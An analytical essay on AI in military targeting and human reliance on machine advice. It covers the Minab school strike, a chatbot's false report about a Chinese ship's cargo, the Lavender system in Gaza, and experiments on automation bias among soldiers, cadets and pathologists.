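Satellite images from 2013 show the school building inside the same compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Washington Post (2026) examined later images with outside experts and found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The American database continued to list the building as a military naval facility.

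One analyst did notice the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the people who planned strikes. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends on people typing in updates, according to The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times after 2019 without correcting the entry, perhaps because Iran's navy had long been a low priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the database. Central Command then used the agency's outdated information to create the coordinates for the strike, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

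The imagery behind the decision was reportedly seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the new entrances and the play area already existed, so it may have shown that the building was a school. The label on the building was certainly out of date, but a reviewer who did not compare it with anything else had little reason to doubt it.

Some commanders had reason to recheck the intelligence. The Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which draws on a CNN story. Reed's *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026) quotes the same story's sources as saying that senior officials learned the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted" but added the targets to the strike list anyway. Two sources attributed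 this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

An alert based on an entry's age would flag an unchanged barracks as readily as a school. American target data in Syria was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, so the same warning may have appeared on much of the Iranian target list. This could explain why hurried commanders passed over it, though it does not excuse them.

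The Pentagon had also cut its civilian protection teams by about 90 per cent, and the one at Central Command went from ten people to one, Калинин reports. No member of that team checked the Minab site before the strike. If comparing one target with current maps and images took ten minutes, ten people could check 1,000 targets in about 17 hours of work each. One person would need 167 hours, or about a week of working around the clock.

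American doctrine also provides for an optional check, called target vetting, of whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, but it remains unclear whether Central Command carried out the vetting.

These accounts describe haste and a heavy workload, but none includes a measure of acute stress. The building had been on a list for years, so the planners were not as pressed for time as the captain of the *Vincennes*, who had less than four minutes to decide.

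### People, software or both

The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Journalists have described parts of it, and the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran issued its own findings in September. Two articles report those findings, AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) and Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), written for the campaigning site Antiwar.com.

| Account | Evidence | What failed | Maven's part |
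|---|---|---|---|
| Albergotti, March | Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign | Analysts missed changes in the images and public information about the school | None, and more AI might have prevented the strike |
| Cohen, July | Anonymous sources | Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Cohen does not mention it |
| Bloomberg, September, as relayed by Калинин | Pentagon officials familiar with the internal investigation | An old entry, unconnected systems and overconfidence | Some staff expected it to detect outdated or conflicting intelligence |
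| UN mission, September, as relayed by AP and Anzalone | 73 interviews, satellite images, photographs and video for its whole report on Iran, with no reply from the US | Verification of the target, to a degree the mission called reckless | Neither article mentions it |

Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search or a closer look at the images would have revealed the school. This is probably right about what AI could have done, but Albergotti was already treating the suspicion of AI as refuted on 18 March, weeks before the investigating officer submitted a first report. The article also covers only whether software picked the school, and leaves open whether the software made people check less carefully.

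Bloomberg's sources suggest that it did. If Central Command staff believed that Maven would detect stale data, they had less reason to look for it themselves and would have been reassured when no alarm appeared. This is the omission form of automation bias, which later experiments in this field test directly. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the source data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. The reply is fair about the data, but it also means that some staff were relying on Maven for a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility.

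CNN's sources and Bloomberg's sources describe nearly opposite failures. In one version, people dismissed a correct automated warning, and in the other they waited for a warning that never came. Both accounts could be true of different people, for instance if commanders cleared the alerts while compiling the list and staff further along saw only the finished list. None of the published accounts settles this.

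The UN mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", so the missiles did not stray from the base next door. The planners may not have known it was a school, since someone who mistook it for a naval building would have aimed at the same spot. The mission still called the failure "beyond mere negligence" and found recklessness, which roughly means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports the same conclusion. If CNN's sources are right, the bypassed alerts would support that finding much better than the outdated entry alone. But the mission's standard, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than a criminal court's, and the US had not answered its requests for information and meetings. The finding also concerns "the US" and does not identify an officer who took the risk.

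Maven's role therefore remains largely unknown. The accounts do not show whether the system ranked the Minab building or matched it to a missile, whether a screen displayed the date of the last verification, or whether the tool holding the 2019 note was among Maven's sources. The New York Times reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data programs were to blame, but their findings are in the unpublished report. The false entry would have existed without Maven, and a missile might still have hit the building. Maven's speed may have contributed more than any single output, because staff who prepare hundreds of targets in a day can give less attention to each one.

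### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that the objective is military and not civilian. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military. Under Article 52, if there is doubt about whether a place normally used by civilians, such as a school, is serving a military purpose, attackers must presume that it is not. The US signed the protocol but never ratified it, so Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) relies on customary international law, which contains the same duty to verify and binds states that have not ratified the treaty.

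States generally understand "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time. The captain of a ship under attack can do little to verify what an approaching aircraft is. The planners of the Minab strike could do more to verify their target, because it was a fixed building and their own side chose when the war would begin. Albergotti notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

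Hitting many targets at once can protect the attacker's own forces, since a slower start gives the enemy time to respond. A commander might also argue that nobody can examine 1,000 targets so closely. These are reasons to attack the verified targets first, but the others still need to be verified, especially when a school or a clinic may be among them.

Article 57 applies to planners as well as the person who gives the order. In the legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails*, Orenstein (2026) traces the error to the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated coding of the target. Central Command turned that coding into coordinates, and senior commanders approved the list. A commander cannot meet the duty under Article 57 merely by pointing out that the target was in the database, but it is harder to say how responsibility should be divided among these people.

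### What changed after the strike

Within a week of the strike, analysts had completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment, which indicated that the US had hit the school. Cohen reports that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage, a review of all the relevant imagery and intelligence. He also reports that Central Command had allowed only a handful of officers to know what investigators learned in interviews. Commanders still choosing targets in Iran therefore could not learn from the mistake. But a US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and needed more time because the failures went back years. In July, AP (2026) found that there was still no final accounting after more than 120 days, although the military had evidence about the strike almost immediately.

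Meanwhile the Pentagon extended its use of AI. The department's AI chief said Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In the month of the strike, the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions, according to the Government Accountability Office, the congressional auditor (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

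Some targeting experts want to use AI to re-check intelligence. Software could compare each target entry with public services such as Google Maps and flag conflicts for a person to examine. The Decoder describes a later Pentagon initiative on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, as a move in this direction. The idea has merit because it could make human review manageable. If the software flagged 50 of 1,000 targets, one person spending ten minutes on each could examine all 50 in a little over eight hours.

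The other 950 targets would then not be examined this way, and staff might treat the absence of a flag as proof that a target was sound. Some had already relied on Maven in that way. A new flag would also be useless if commanders could bypass it as they bypassed the old ones, so it would have to block the target until a named person had looked at the evidence and recorded a reason for going ahead. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a moribund career field and said he could barely find people for it as early as 2017, so it may be harder to find people to examine the targets than to provide the software.

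### The report about the Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the ship incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The intelligence report circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran. It described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and caused immediate alarm.

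Four anonymous sources told CNN that American forces prepared to intercept the ship. The forces came close to boarding it, according to AFP's summary in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The sources said officials called off the operation after determining that a chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo. One source described the report as "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026) places the discovery shortly before the planned operation. Boarding a nuclear power's ship on false grounds would have been dangerous, although the remark about a war is one person's judgment and China might have limited itself to a protest.

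CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying or where it was going, and AFP's summary does not explain how the chatbot went wrong. The chatbot may have invented a detail, mistranslated a cargo list, or named an item correctly but exaggerated what it was for. The analyst may also have asked a leading question. These possibilities call for different remedies, since a better translation would not correct an exaggerated inference. The article blames the chatbot for the misidentification, but the newspaper's summary line blames the analyst.

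How officials caught the error matters just as much. If a routine check of the sources exposed it, the military's safeguards worked, though late, but if another agency happened to know what was on board, the outcome depended on luck. This is also unclear from AFP's summary, and Central Command did not immediately respond to AFP's questions.

### How doubt disappears on the way up

A weak inference can become a firm statement without anyone lying, because each person who makes the text clearer and shorter can also remove a little of the doubt. In an invented example, a ship's cargo list includes frequency converters, which factories use to control motors and enrichment plants use to run centrifuges. A chatbot describes the items as "consistent with" uranium enrichment. The analyst, who has a deadline, writes that the ship "is assessed to be carrying" enrichment equipment. A staff officer shortens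 this for the commander to "Chinese ship carrying nuclear components".

The lost doubt can be large. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the chatbot has read the list correctly. If it has, there is an 80 per cent chance that the converters are good enough for enrichment. If they are, there is a 50 per cent chance that the buyer wants them for weapons rather than for a factory. The whole claim then has a 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36 per cent, chance of being true. No single step looks reckless, but the claim is more likely false than true, and a commander who reads "carrying" will assume it is almost certain.

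Chatbots make this worse because they write equally smooth prose whether the evidence is good or bad. An analyst's rough notes might contain a gap or a question mark that would prompt a reader to ask for more. Wide circulation can also make a claim seem better supported than it is, because a commander who reads it in summaries from three offices may count three reports when all three repeat one chatbot answer.

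American intelligence agencies already have rules against this. Intelligence Community Directive 203, their common standard for analysis, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and explain their uncertainty. It assigns probability ranges to words such as "likely", which means 55 to 80 per cent. It also separates the likelihood that something is true from confidence, which reflects how good the evidence is. An analyst can think a claim likely and still have low confidence in that judgment because it depends on a single document.

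In the invented example, a confidence label would have changed the commander's line to something like "possible enrichment equipment, low confidence, one cargo list read by a chatbot". Source tracing would have let the commander's staff open the list and see which words came from it and which came from the software. For the real ship, source tracing would have shown whether any record of a nuclear cargo existed apart from the chatbot's answer. The label has to come from a person who has checked the source, because a chatbot's own confidence figure may be no more reliable than its claim.

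A useful label for the Minab building would have been just as short: "naval facility, last verified" and a date. The 2019 note would have had to appear beside it. Commanders reportedly did receive warnings about the age of the intelligence, so a label alone might not have stopped the strike, but everyone who later worked from the list would have seen that the intelligence might be out of date.

### What the people in charge could question

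People with authority approved the strike on Minab and ordered the preparations to intercept the ship, but they relied on conclusions that had become separated from the evidence, so they could not readily question them. To do so, the officer who approved the target list would have had to ask for new images of one building among hundreds, and the officer preparing the interception would have had to know that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Both still had the formal power to approve, but they had less control over how the evidence was interpreted. This excuses the senior commanders in the Minab case least, because according to CNN's sources they had the warnings and chose speed.

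Officials probably caught the mistake about the ship and not the one about the school largely because the ship got more attention. A report that could lead to a clash with China alarms many people, some of whom will want to see the evidence, while one line in a list of 1,000 Iranian targets does not cause that alarm. Officials also had more time to reconsider the interception, since it took planning and they could cancel it until the boarding began. A Tomahawk strike does not allow comparable time. Two cases cannot prove this explanation, and mistakes that nobody discovered would not be in the news.

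### Does AI make targeting more accurate overall?

The best defence of AI in targeting is that people make these mistakes too, perhaps more often. The error in Minab began with analysts and a neglected database. Software that compared images could have exposed it. Albergotti compares AI in targeting to self-driving cars, which have some horrific accidents but fewer fatal ones than human drivers. On this view, banning AI after Minab would remove the tool most likely to prevent the next such strike.

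One weakness in the analogy is that regulators can calculate crashes per mile driven, but the public has no comparable figures for air strikes. It rarely learns which strikes used AI, and the military that carried out a strike often decides whether the dead were civilians. The number of wrongful strikes also depends on how many strikes a force carries out. If AI cuts the share of strikes that wrongly hit civilians from 2 per cent to 1 per cent but lets a force carry out 300 strikes instead of 100, the number of wrongful strikes rises from two to three. Albergotti accepts that automation could produce deadly errors at scale.

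Shabibi tested the defence against an earlier case. Maven's computer vision reached the American base at Baledogle, Somalia, in December 2017, when US forces had been carrying out raids and drone strikes in the country for more than a decade. The Airwars analysis, published on 18 November 2026, found that civilian harm increased after the technology arrived and found no evidence that AI had reduced it.

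This counts against any confident claim that AI makes targeting safer, but it does not show that Maven caused the increase. The military keeps secret which strikes the software aided, so the analysis cannot compare strikes with and without it. At about the same time, in March 2017, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, which could have raised civilian deaths without any AI. Maven's integration lead described Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars, which makes it a poor guide to places with stricter rules. The software was also an early version that recognised objects in images and video, while the 2026 system combines many kinds of data and uses language models.

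A correct output can still contribute to a wrongful attack, as happened in Syria in 2019. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. Two of them died, and the third, a father of five named Barakat, lost his right arm. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection could not establish who was in it. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

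## Experiments with soldiers and targeting advice

Investigators of the Minab strike and the Chinese ship could not tell how much people had deferred to software, because nobody knew what they would have decided without it. Experimenters can measure deference by asking people for a decision before and after they see the advice. In four recent studies, three of them with soldiers or trainee officers, people mostly deferred to machines less than critics of military AI expect. But reports from Gaza describe officers who approved a machine's suggestions in about 20 seconds.

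### How to measure reliance

To measure how much people rely on a machine's advice, researchers can record a first answer, show the advice and then ask for a final answer. This is better than the simplest measure, how often the final answer agrees with the machine's, because people often agree with a machine by coincidence. Over-reliance is the share of initially right answers that people change to wrong ones after wrong advice. Under-reliance is the share of initially wrong answers that people keep after right advice.

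Suppose an officer classifies 100 aircraft as friendly or hostile. The officer's first answers are right 70 times, and the machine's advice is right 80 times.

| First answer | Advice | Aircraft | What the officer does | Final answers that are right | Final answers that match the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps all 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Changes 5 | 5 | 5 |
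| Wrong | Right | 20 | Changes 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps all 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | | 100 | | 70 | 80 |

The officer agrees with the machine in 80 of 100 cases, but in 70 of those the officer had already chosen the same answer before seeing any advice. The agreement rate is therefore not evidence of well-judged trust, even though it equals the machine's accuracy. When the officer is right at first and the advice is wrong, the officer abandons the right answer in five of ten cases, so over-reliance is 50 per cent. When the officer is wrong at first and the advice is right, the officer keeps the wrong answer in 15 of 20 cases, so under-reliance is 75 per cent. The officer's final score is 70, the same as without the machine, and would have been 80 if the officer had accepted every suggestion.

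These two rates suit choices between fixed options. When the answer is a number, people can move partway towards the advice, so researchers use a measure called weight of advice instead.

### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, judging by the shape of its wings and tail. Each person completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds. In the test rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft, and some of its features were partly or fully hidden.

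In most rounds, participants gave a first answer, received a suggestion, and could then change their answer. The suggestion came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and the researchers described this source as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. They chose at random whether the suggestion was right.

People changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. They switched most often for a human when the source was described as well trained, and more often for the AI when it was described as still in training. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they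 understand it.

That goes further than the data support, because some of the advice was right, and people who switched to follow it were correcting a mistake rather than over-relying on it. An appendix gives a better measure of over-reliance by comparing switches from wrong to right with switches from right to wrong. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that went from wrong to right rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased. This comparison still leaves out everyone who kept their first answer.

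The participants were also bad at the task, averaging 2.65 right answers out of five in practice, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who does little better than chance has little to lose by following a source that the researchers call well tested.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 of them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets changed their answer after 14 per cent of suggestions, and the survey group after 23 per cent.

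To measure harmful reliance on AI advice, the researchers looked at the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent. These percentages understate the problem because they appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers' model gives rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

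Over-reliance as defined above would be higher still, because some participants had already chosen the wrong answer and so could not abandon a right one. In practice rounds, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent. If each group did as well in the easier test rounds, over-reliance was about 11 per cent among cadets and 35 per cent among the public. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit, but by these estimates the cadets' advantage is larger than in the published figures.

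The results for the opposite error, rejecting right advice, are much less useful. The paper reports algorithm aversion rates of 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public, and concludes that people were far more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice. But it counts people as following advice only if they changed their answer. If half of the suggestions were right, the cadets' figure would mean that they rejected almost nine out of ten right suggestions. The count therefore almost certainly includes people who already agreed with the right advice and had nothing to change, so the true rate of under-reliance remains unknown.

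Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful, although they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were more sceptical of AI than the public. When asked whether AI is more accurate than humans, more cadets disagreed than agreed, by 6.9 percentage points, whereas more of the public agreed, by 26.6 points. But the public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores and AI background, but cannot separate the effect of West Point from that of those three years.

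The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the source was well tested, which the researchers took as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the researchers had randomised the accuracy of the advice separately from the description, so the source described as well tested was no more likely to be right. Officers often have nothing better to go on than a description like the one the cadets responded to, and a supplier could write the same about a poor system.

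This design can detect cadets' errors of commission but not errors of omission, such as the one that Bloomberg's sources described at Minab.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky asked participants whether to approve a strike. That decision is graver than one about a picture of an aircraft, where a wrong answer harms nobody, even in the scenario. The researchers built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026).

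The main result, described in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), was that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike was likely to harm many civilians. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

The second experiment gave participants more detail about the intelligence. A reader who commented on Schneier's post describes scenarios with three points of source data. Shereshevsky writes that the extra detail eliminated the gap between human and machine advice, while the abstract says only that it reduced the aversion. The commenter also notes that participants who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, as did men and political conservatives.

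The comparison shows that these personnel trusted the machine less than they trusted colleagues, but not how well they would catch the machine's mistakes. Measuring that requires a known right answer for each case. For example, an officer who approved 95 per cent of the strikes proposed by colleagues and 90 per cent of those proposed by a machine would count as averse to the machine by this test, despite approving most of its proposals.

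A smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement either. Source data help an officer who can judge whether the data support the conclusion. If the same software selected the data, or if one of the sources is wrong, the extra detail could make a bad target more convincing.

The West Point cadets did not share this aversion, since they switched about equally often for human and AI advice. The stakes may explain the difference. In the Israeli study, the gap was widest when the expected harm to civilians was high, whereas the cadets were only naming aircraft.

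### Shoot or hold fire

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested a different kind of advice for the Australian Army in 2024. Eighty-one trainee officers each operated a simulated remote weapon through 12 film clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone appeared near friendly soldiers. The trainees could shoot by clicking a mouse, but their orders allowed this only after they had positively identified hostile intent.

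The researchers overlaid some clips with boxes and labels like those of object-recognition software. Some labels were right and others were wrong, but neither kind had a statistically significant effect on whether the trainees made the correct decision.

The object in the stranger's hands mattered much more. If the model is an ordinary logistic regression, the published estimates for the sharper footage in the first series of clips imply that trainees decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the object was a rifle, but only about 29 per cent of the time when it was a camera. If so, the trainees shot most of the people with cameras, and correct labels did not noticeably reduce these errors despite ample room for improvement.

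The trainees may have ignored the labels because the researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong. They could also see the scene for themselves, unlike an officer who receives a name and a score. With only 81 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect.

Dobos and colleagues point out that both supporters and critics of military AI assume soldiers will pay attention to it. Critics fear, for instance, that soldiers will take less care if they can blame the machine. The Australian results do not rule this out, but a soldier is unlikely to rely on a tool that does not influence the decision.

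### Lavender and the 20 seconds

Lavender is an Israeli database that combines people's phone records, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person, and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action (*Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). Most of what the public knows about it comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call first reported on its use in Gaza, as Sharma (2024) recounts in *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas*.

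In a passage quoted by another of Schneier's readers, *Black Box Warfare* repeats the central claims that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign and that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Fortune (2024) reports that operators mostly used that time to confirm that the target was a man, but notes that the sources were anonymous and that it could not verify their accounts.

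The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It called Lavender a "database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", as Fortune also reports. *JUSTICE*, a legal journal, describes an Israeli procedure under which a trained and authorised human analyst must always identify the target. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, think the early reports were probably wrong to say operators had only seconds to decide. They think the military's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

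The documentary *NAZA*, whose title is the Israeli army's acronym for collateral damage, revived the dispute in September 2026. *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the film draws on 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence personnel and on earlier journalism, so it is not fully independent confirmation. The military denied that it had let AI select targets (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*). It also said that some of the witnesses were not fully qualified to testify (Shapiro, 2026, *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*).

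These denials mostly concern who made the decision, whereas the original claim was about how carefully they made it. A trained analyst could spend 20 seconds on a name, confirm that it belongs to a man and still satisfy a rule that a human must identify the target. The military could settle the matter by publishing its approval logs. Until it does, the 20-second figure rests on anonymous testimony. This is a reason for caution but not for dismissing the claim, since serving personnel who speak about secret systems can rarely give their names.

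### Why officers at war might approve so quickly

If the reports are accurate, they do not necessarily contradict the experiments. People can trust a machine less than a colleague and still approve most of its proposals, like the invented officer who approves nine out of ten. A 20-second check is also so brief that something other than trust may explain it.

Orders are probably the best explanation. The opinion piece *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites a published account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, in which the chief of staff said the air force had struck 1,500 targets and Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. The limits on civilian deaths had also loosened. NZ Herald quotes a former military legal adviser who put the acceptable ratio in 2014 at one civilian per high-level militant. Breaking the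 Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimonies, put it at about 15 per low-level Hamas member in the recent war.

An officer under such a demand, following rules that senior commanders have already set, has little reason to ask whether the machine is right. None of the experiments included a commander who wanted more approvals. Kahn and colleagues accept that written procedures could tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The excess trust would then come from a decision by senior officers, not from a bias in the person at the screen. This explanation holds whether the Lavender approvals took 20 seconds or several minutes, which is disputed.

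The number of targets adds to the pressure. By the army's count, it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. Twenty analysts working ten hours a day could check 37,000 names in about a day at 20 seconds per name (206 hours of work), or in about a month at ten minutes per name (almost 6,200 hours). The West Point cadets, by comparison, judged ten aircraft in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes.

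Greater scepticism would not solve this, because an officer can question only the cases that reach the screen. Talbert argues in *The Triage Trap* (2026) that AI can determine which options a commander sees before the commander weighs any of them. Shereshevsky considers the growth in targets a deeper danger than automation bias, even if every target is lawful. In his illustration, a human-led process might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. Armies have often spared lawful targets only because they lacked the capacity to strike them all. Shereshevsky says his argument is theoretical, and none of the four studies tested how people behave as the queue of targets grows.

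Fatigue is plausible too, but there is no direct evidence for it here because a 12-minute survey is too short to reveal it. If fatigue were important, officers would check less carefully towards the end of a shift, and a military could look for this in its own records.

One of Schneier's readers wondered whether the Israeli participants behaved differently because they were being observed. Observation might well have made them more careful than officers in a busy control room, but it should have done so whether a person or a machine proposed the strike. It therefore does not easily explain why participants treated the two kinds of proposal differently, unless they guessed what the researchers were looking for.

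Survey participants also face no real consequences for refusing a strike. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the Israeli project as an experimental survey with simulated decisions. If a participant refuses, no real militant escapes and no superior asks for a reason. An officer in a war may face both consequences, and can avoid them most easily by approving the strike. Like being observed, the lack of consequences would affect how many strikes people approve more than whom they trust.

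None of the four studies induced acute stress, though the two aircraft experiments imposed time limits, the Australian clips lasted about 20 seconds, and the Israeli scenarios described harm to civilians. Dobos and colleagues call for more stressful simulations. Stress could well make wrong advice harder to catch, because it weakens working memory. It could also make people cling to a first impression and ignore good advice. An experiment would have to measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately, because the two could cancel out in a simple count of how often officers agreed with the machine.

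## Clinicians using AI advice under time pressure

The soldiers in those experiments chose between fixed answers, but many medical judgments are numbers. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology specialists for a numerical estimate, first alone and then with AI, and allowed only ten seconds for half of the answers. The specialists relied on the AI slightly more under the time limit. A clinician in a hurry has good reason to take more advice, so this is not necessarily a failing.

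### Ten seconds for a tissue image

The specialists estimated what percentage of the cells in a microscope image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure before they run genetic tests on a tumour, because a sample with too little tumour DNA can produce a false negative and lead to the wrong treatment. For direct DNA sequencing, the threshold is 25 per cent. Counting every cell would be more accurate but would take too long, so pathologists estimate by eye and often disagree.

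Of the 28 participants, 25 were pathologists, and more than half of the group had over 15 years of experience. Each judged 20 images without AI. Two weeks later they judged the same images with an AI estimate on the screen and markings on the cells the AI had detected. In both rounds, ten of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system whose estimates were highly accurate for about half of the images and often far from correct for the rest.

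| Average error, in percentage points | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The AI reduced the average error (p < 0.01). It also seems to have weakened the effect of the countdown, but the interaction was not statistically significant (p = 0.46).

The AI improved the average estimate, but the results were worse at the 25 per cent threshold. In 67 of the 560 answers given with AI, a specialist's estimate crossed the threshold to agree with the AI. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake, and 38 turned a right answer into a wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues count the 38 cases, or 7 per cent of all answers, as automation bias. That percentage depends heavily on how often the AI was wrong and on how many samples lay near the threshold, so it is a poor measure of how a specialist responds to any one piece of wrong advice.

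These harmful changes were equally frequent with and without the countdown (19 each), but their average error was larger with it (27.8 points against 19.4). Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as more severe automation bias. With so few cases and such widely varying errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### How far people move towards advice

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice:

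weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20 per cent, the AI suggests 40 and the pathologist settles on 30. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20), or 0.5. A value of 0 means the pathologist ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

Giving high weight to AI advice can make an estimate more or less accurate. A pathologist who raises an estimate from 20 to 30 per cent after seeing an AI estimate of 40 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. If the true figure is 38 per cent, the pathologist's error falls from 18 points to 8. If it is 18 per cent, the error grows from 2 points to 12, and the sample wrongly passes the threshold for sequencing.

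The best weight to give AI advice depends on how accurate the clinician and the AI are. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight is the clinician's average squared error divided by the sum of both average squared errors. When the two are equally accurate, the weight is 0.5. People usually give advice less weight than that, about 0.3 on average, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite.

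Their own measure was a variant that always stays between 0 and 1. It divides the distance between the first and final estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance from the final estimate to the advice. The mean rose from 0.48 without a time limit to 0.54 with one (p = 0.017).

Rosbach and colleagues treat this as a sign that time pressure strengthens anchoring, people's tendency to stay too close to a number they have just seen. But the countdown made the specialists' own estimates less accurate and left the AI's unchanged, so the specialists should have relied on the AI more. Suppose the AI's typical error was 13.6 points, the same as an unhurried specialist's. The best weight to give the AI's estimate is then 0.50 without the countdown and 0.56 with it, a rise of the same size as the one in the experiment. The assumption is rough but has some support, because the AI's estimate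 was closer to the truth than the specialist's first one in 297 cases and further away in 234.

The measure may also pick up changes that have nothing to do with the AI. The specialists had made their first estimates two weeks earlier, and few people give the same estimate twice. Suppose someone first says 40 per cent, then sees AI advice of 60 and answers 30. They have moved away from the advice, but the variant still gives a reliance of 10 ÷ (10 + 30), or 0.25. If hurried estimates vary more, the countdown could raise the score without making anyone more reliant. A separate statistical model that takes direction into account also estimated a higher weight for the AI's advice under the countdown (0.48 against 0.41), but noisier first estimates could produce that result too. The experiment had no comparison group that repeated the task without AI, which would have shown how much the estimates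 drifted on their own.

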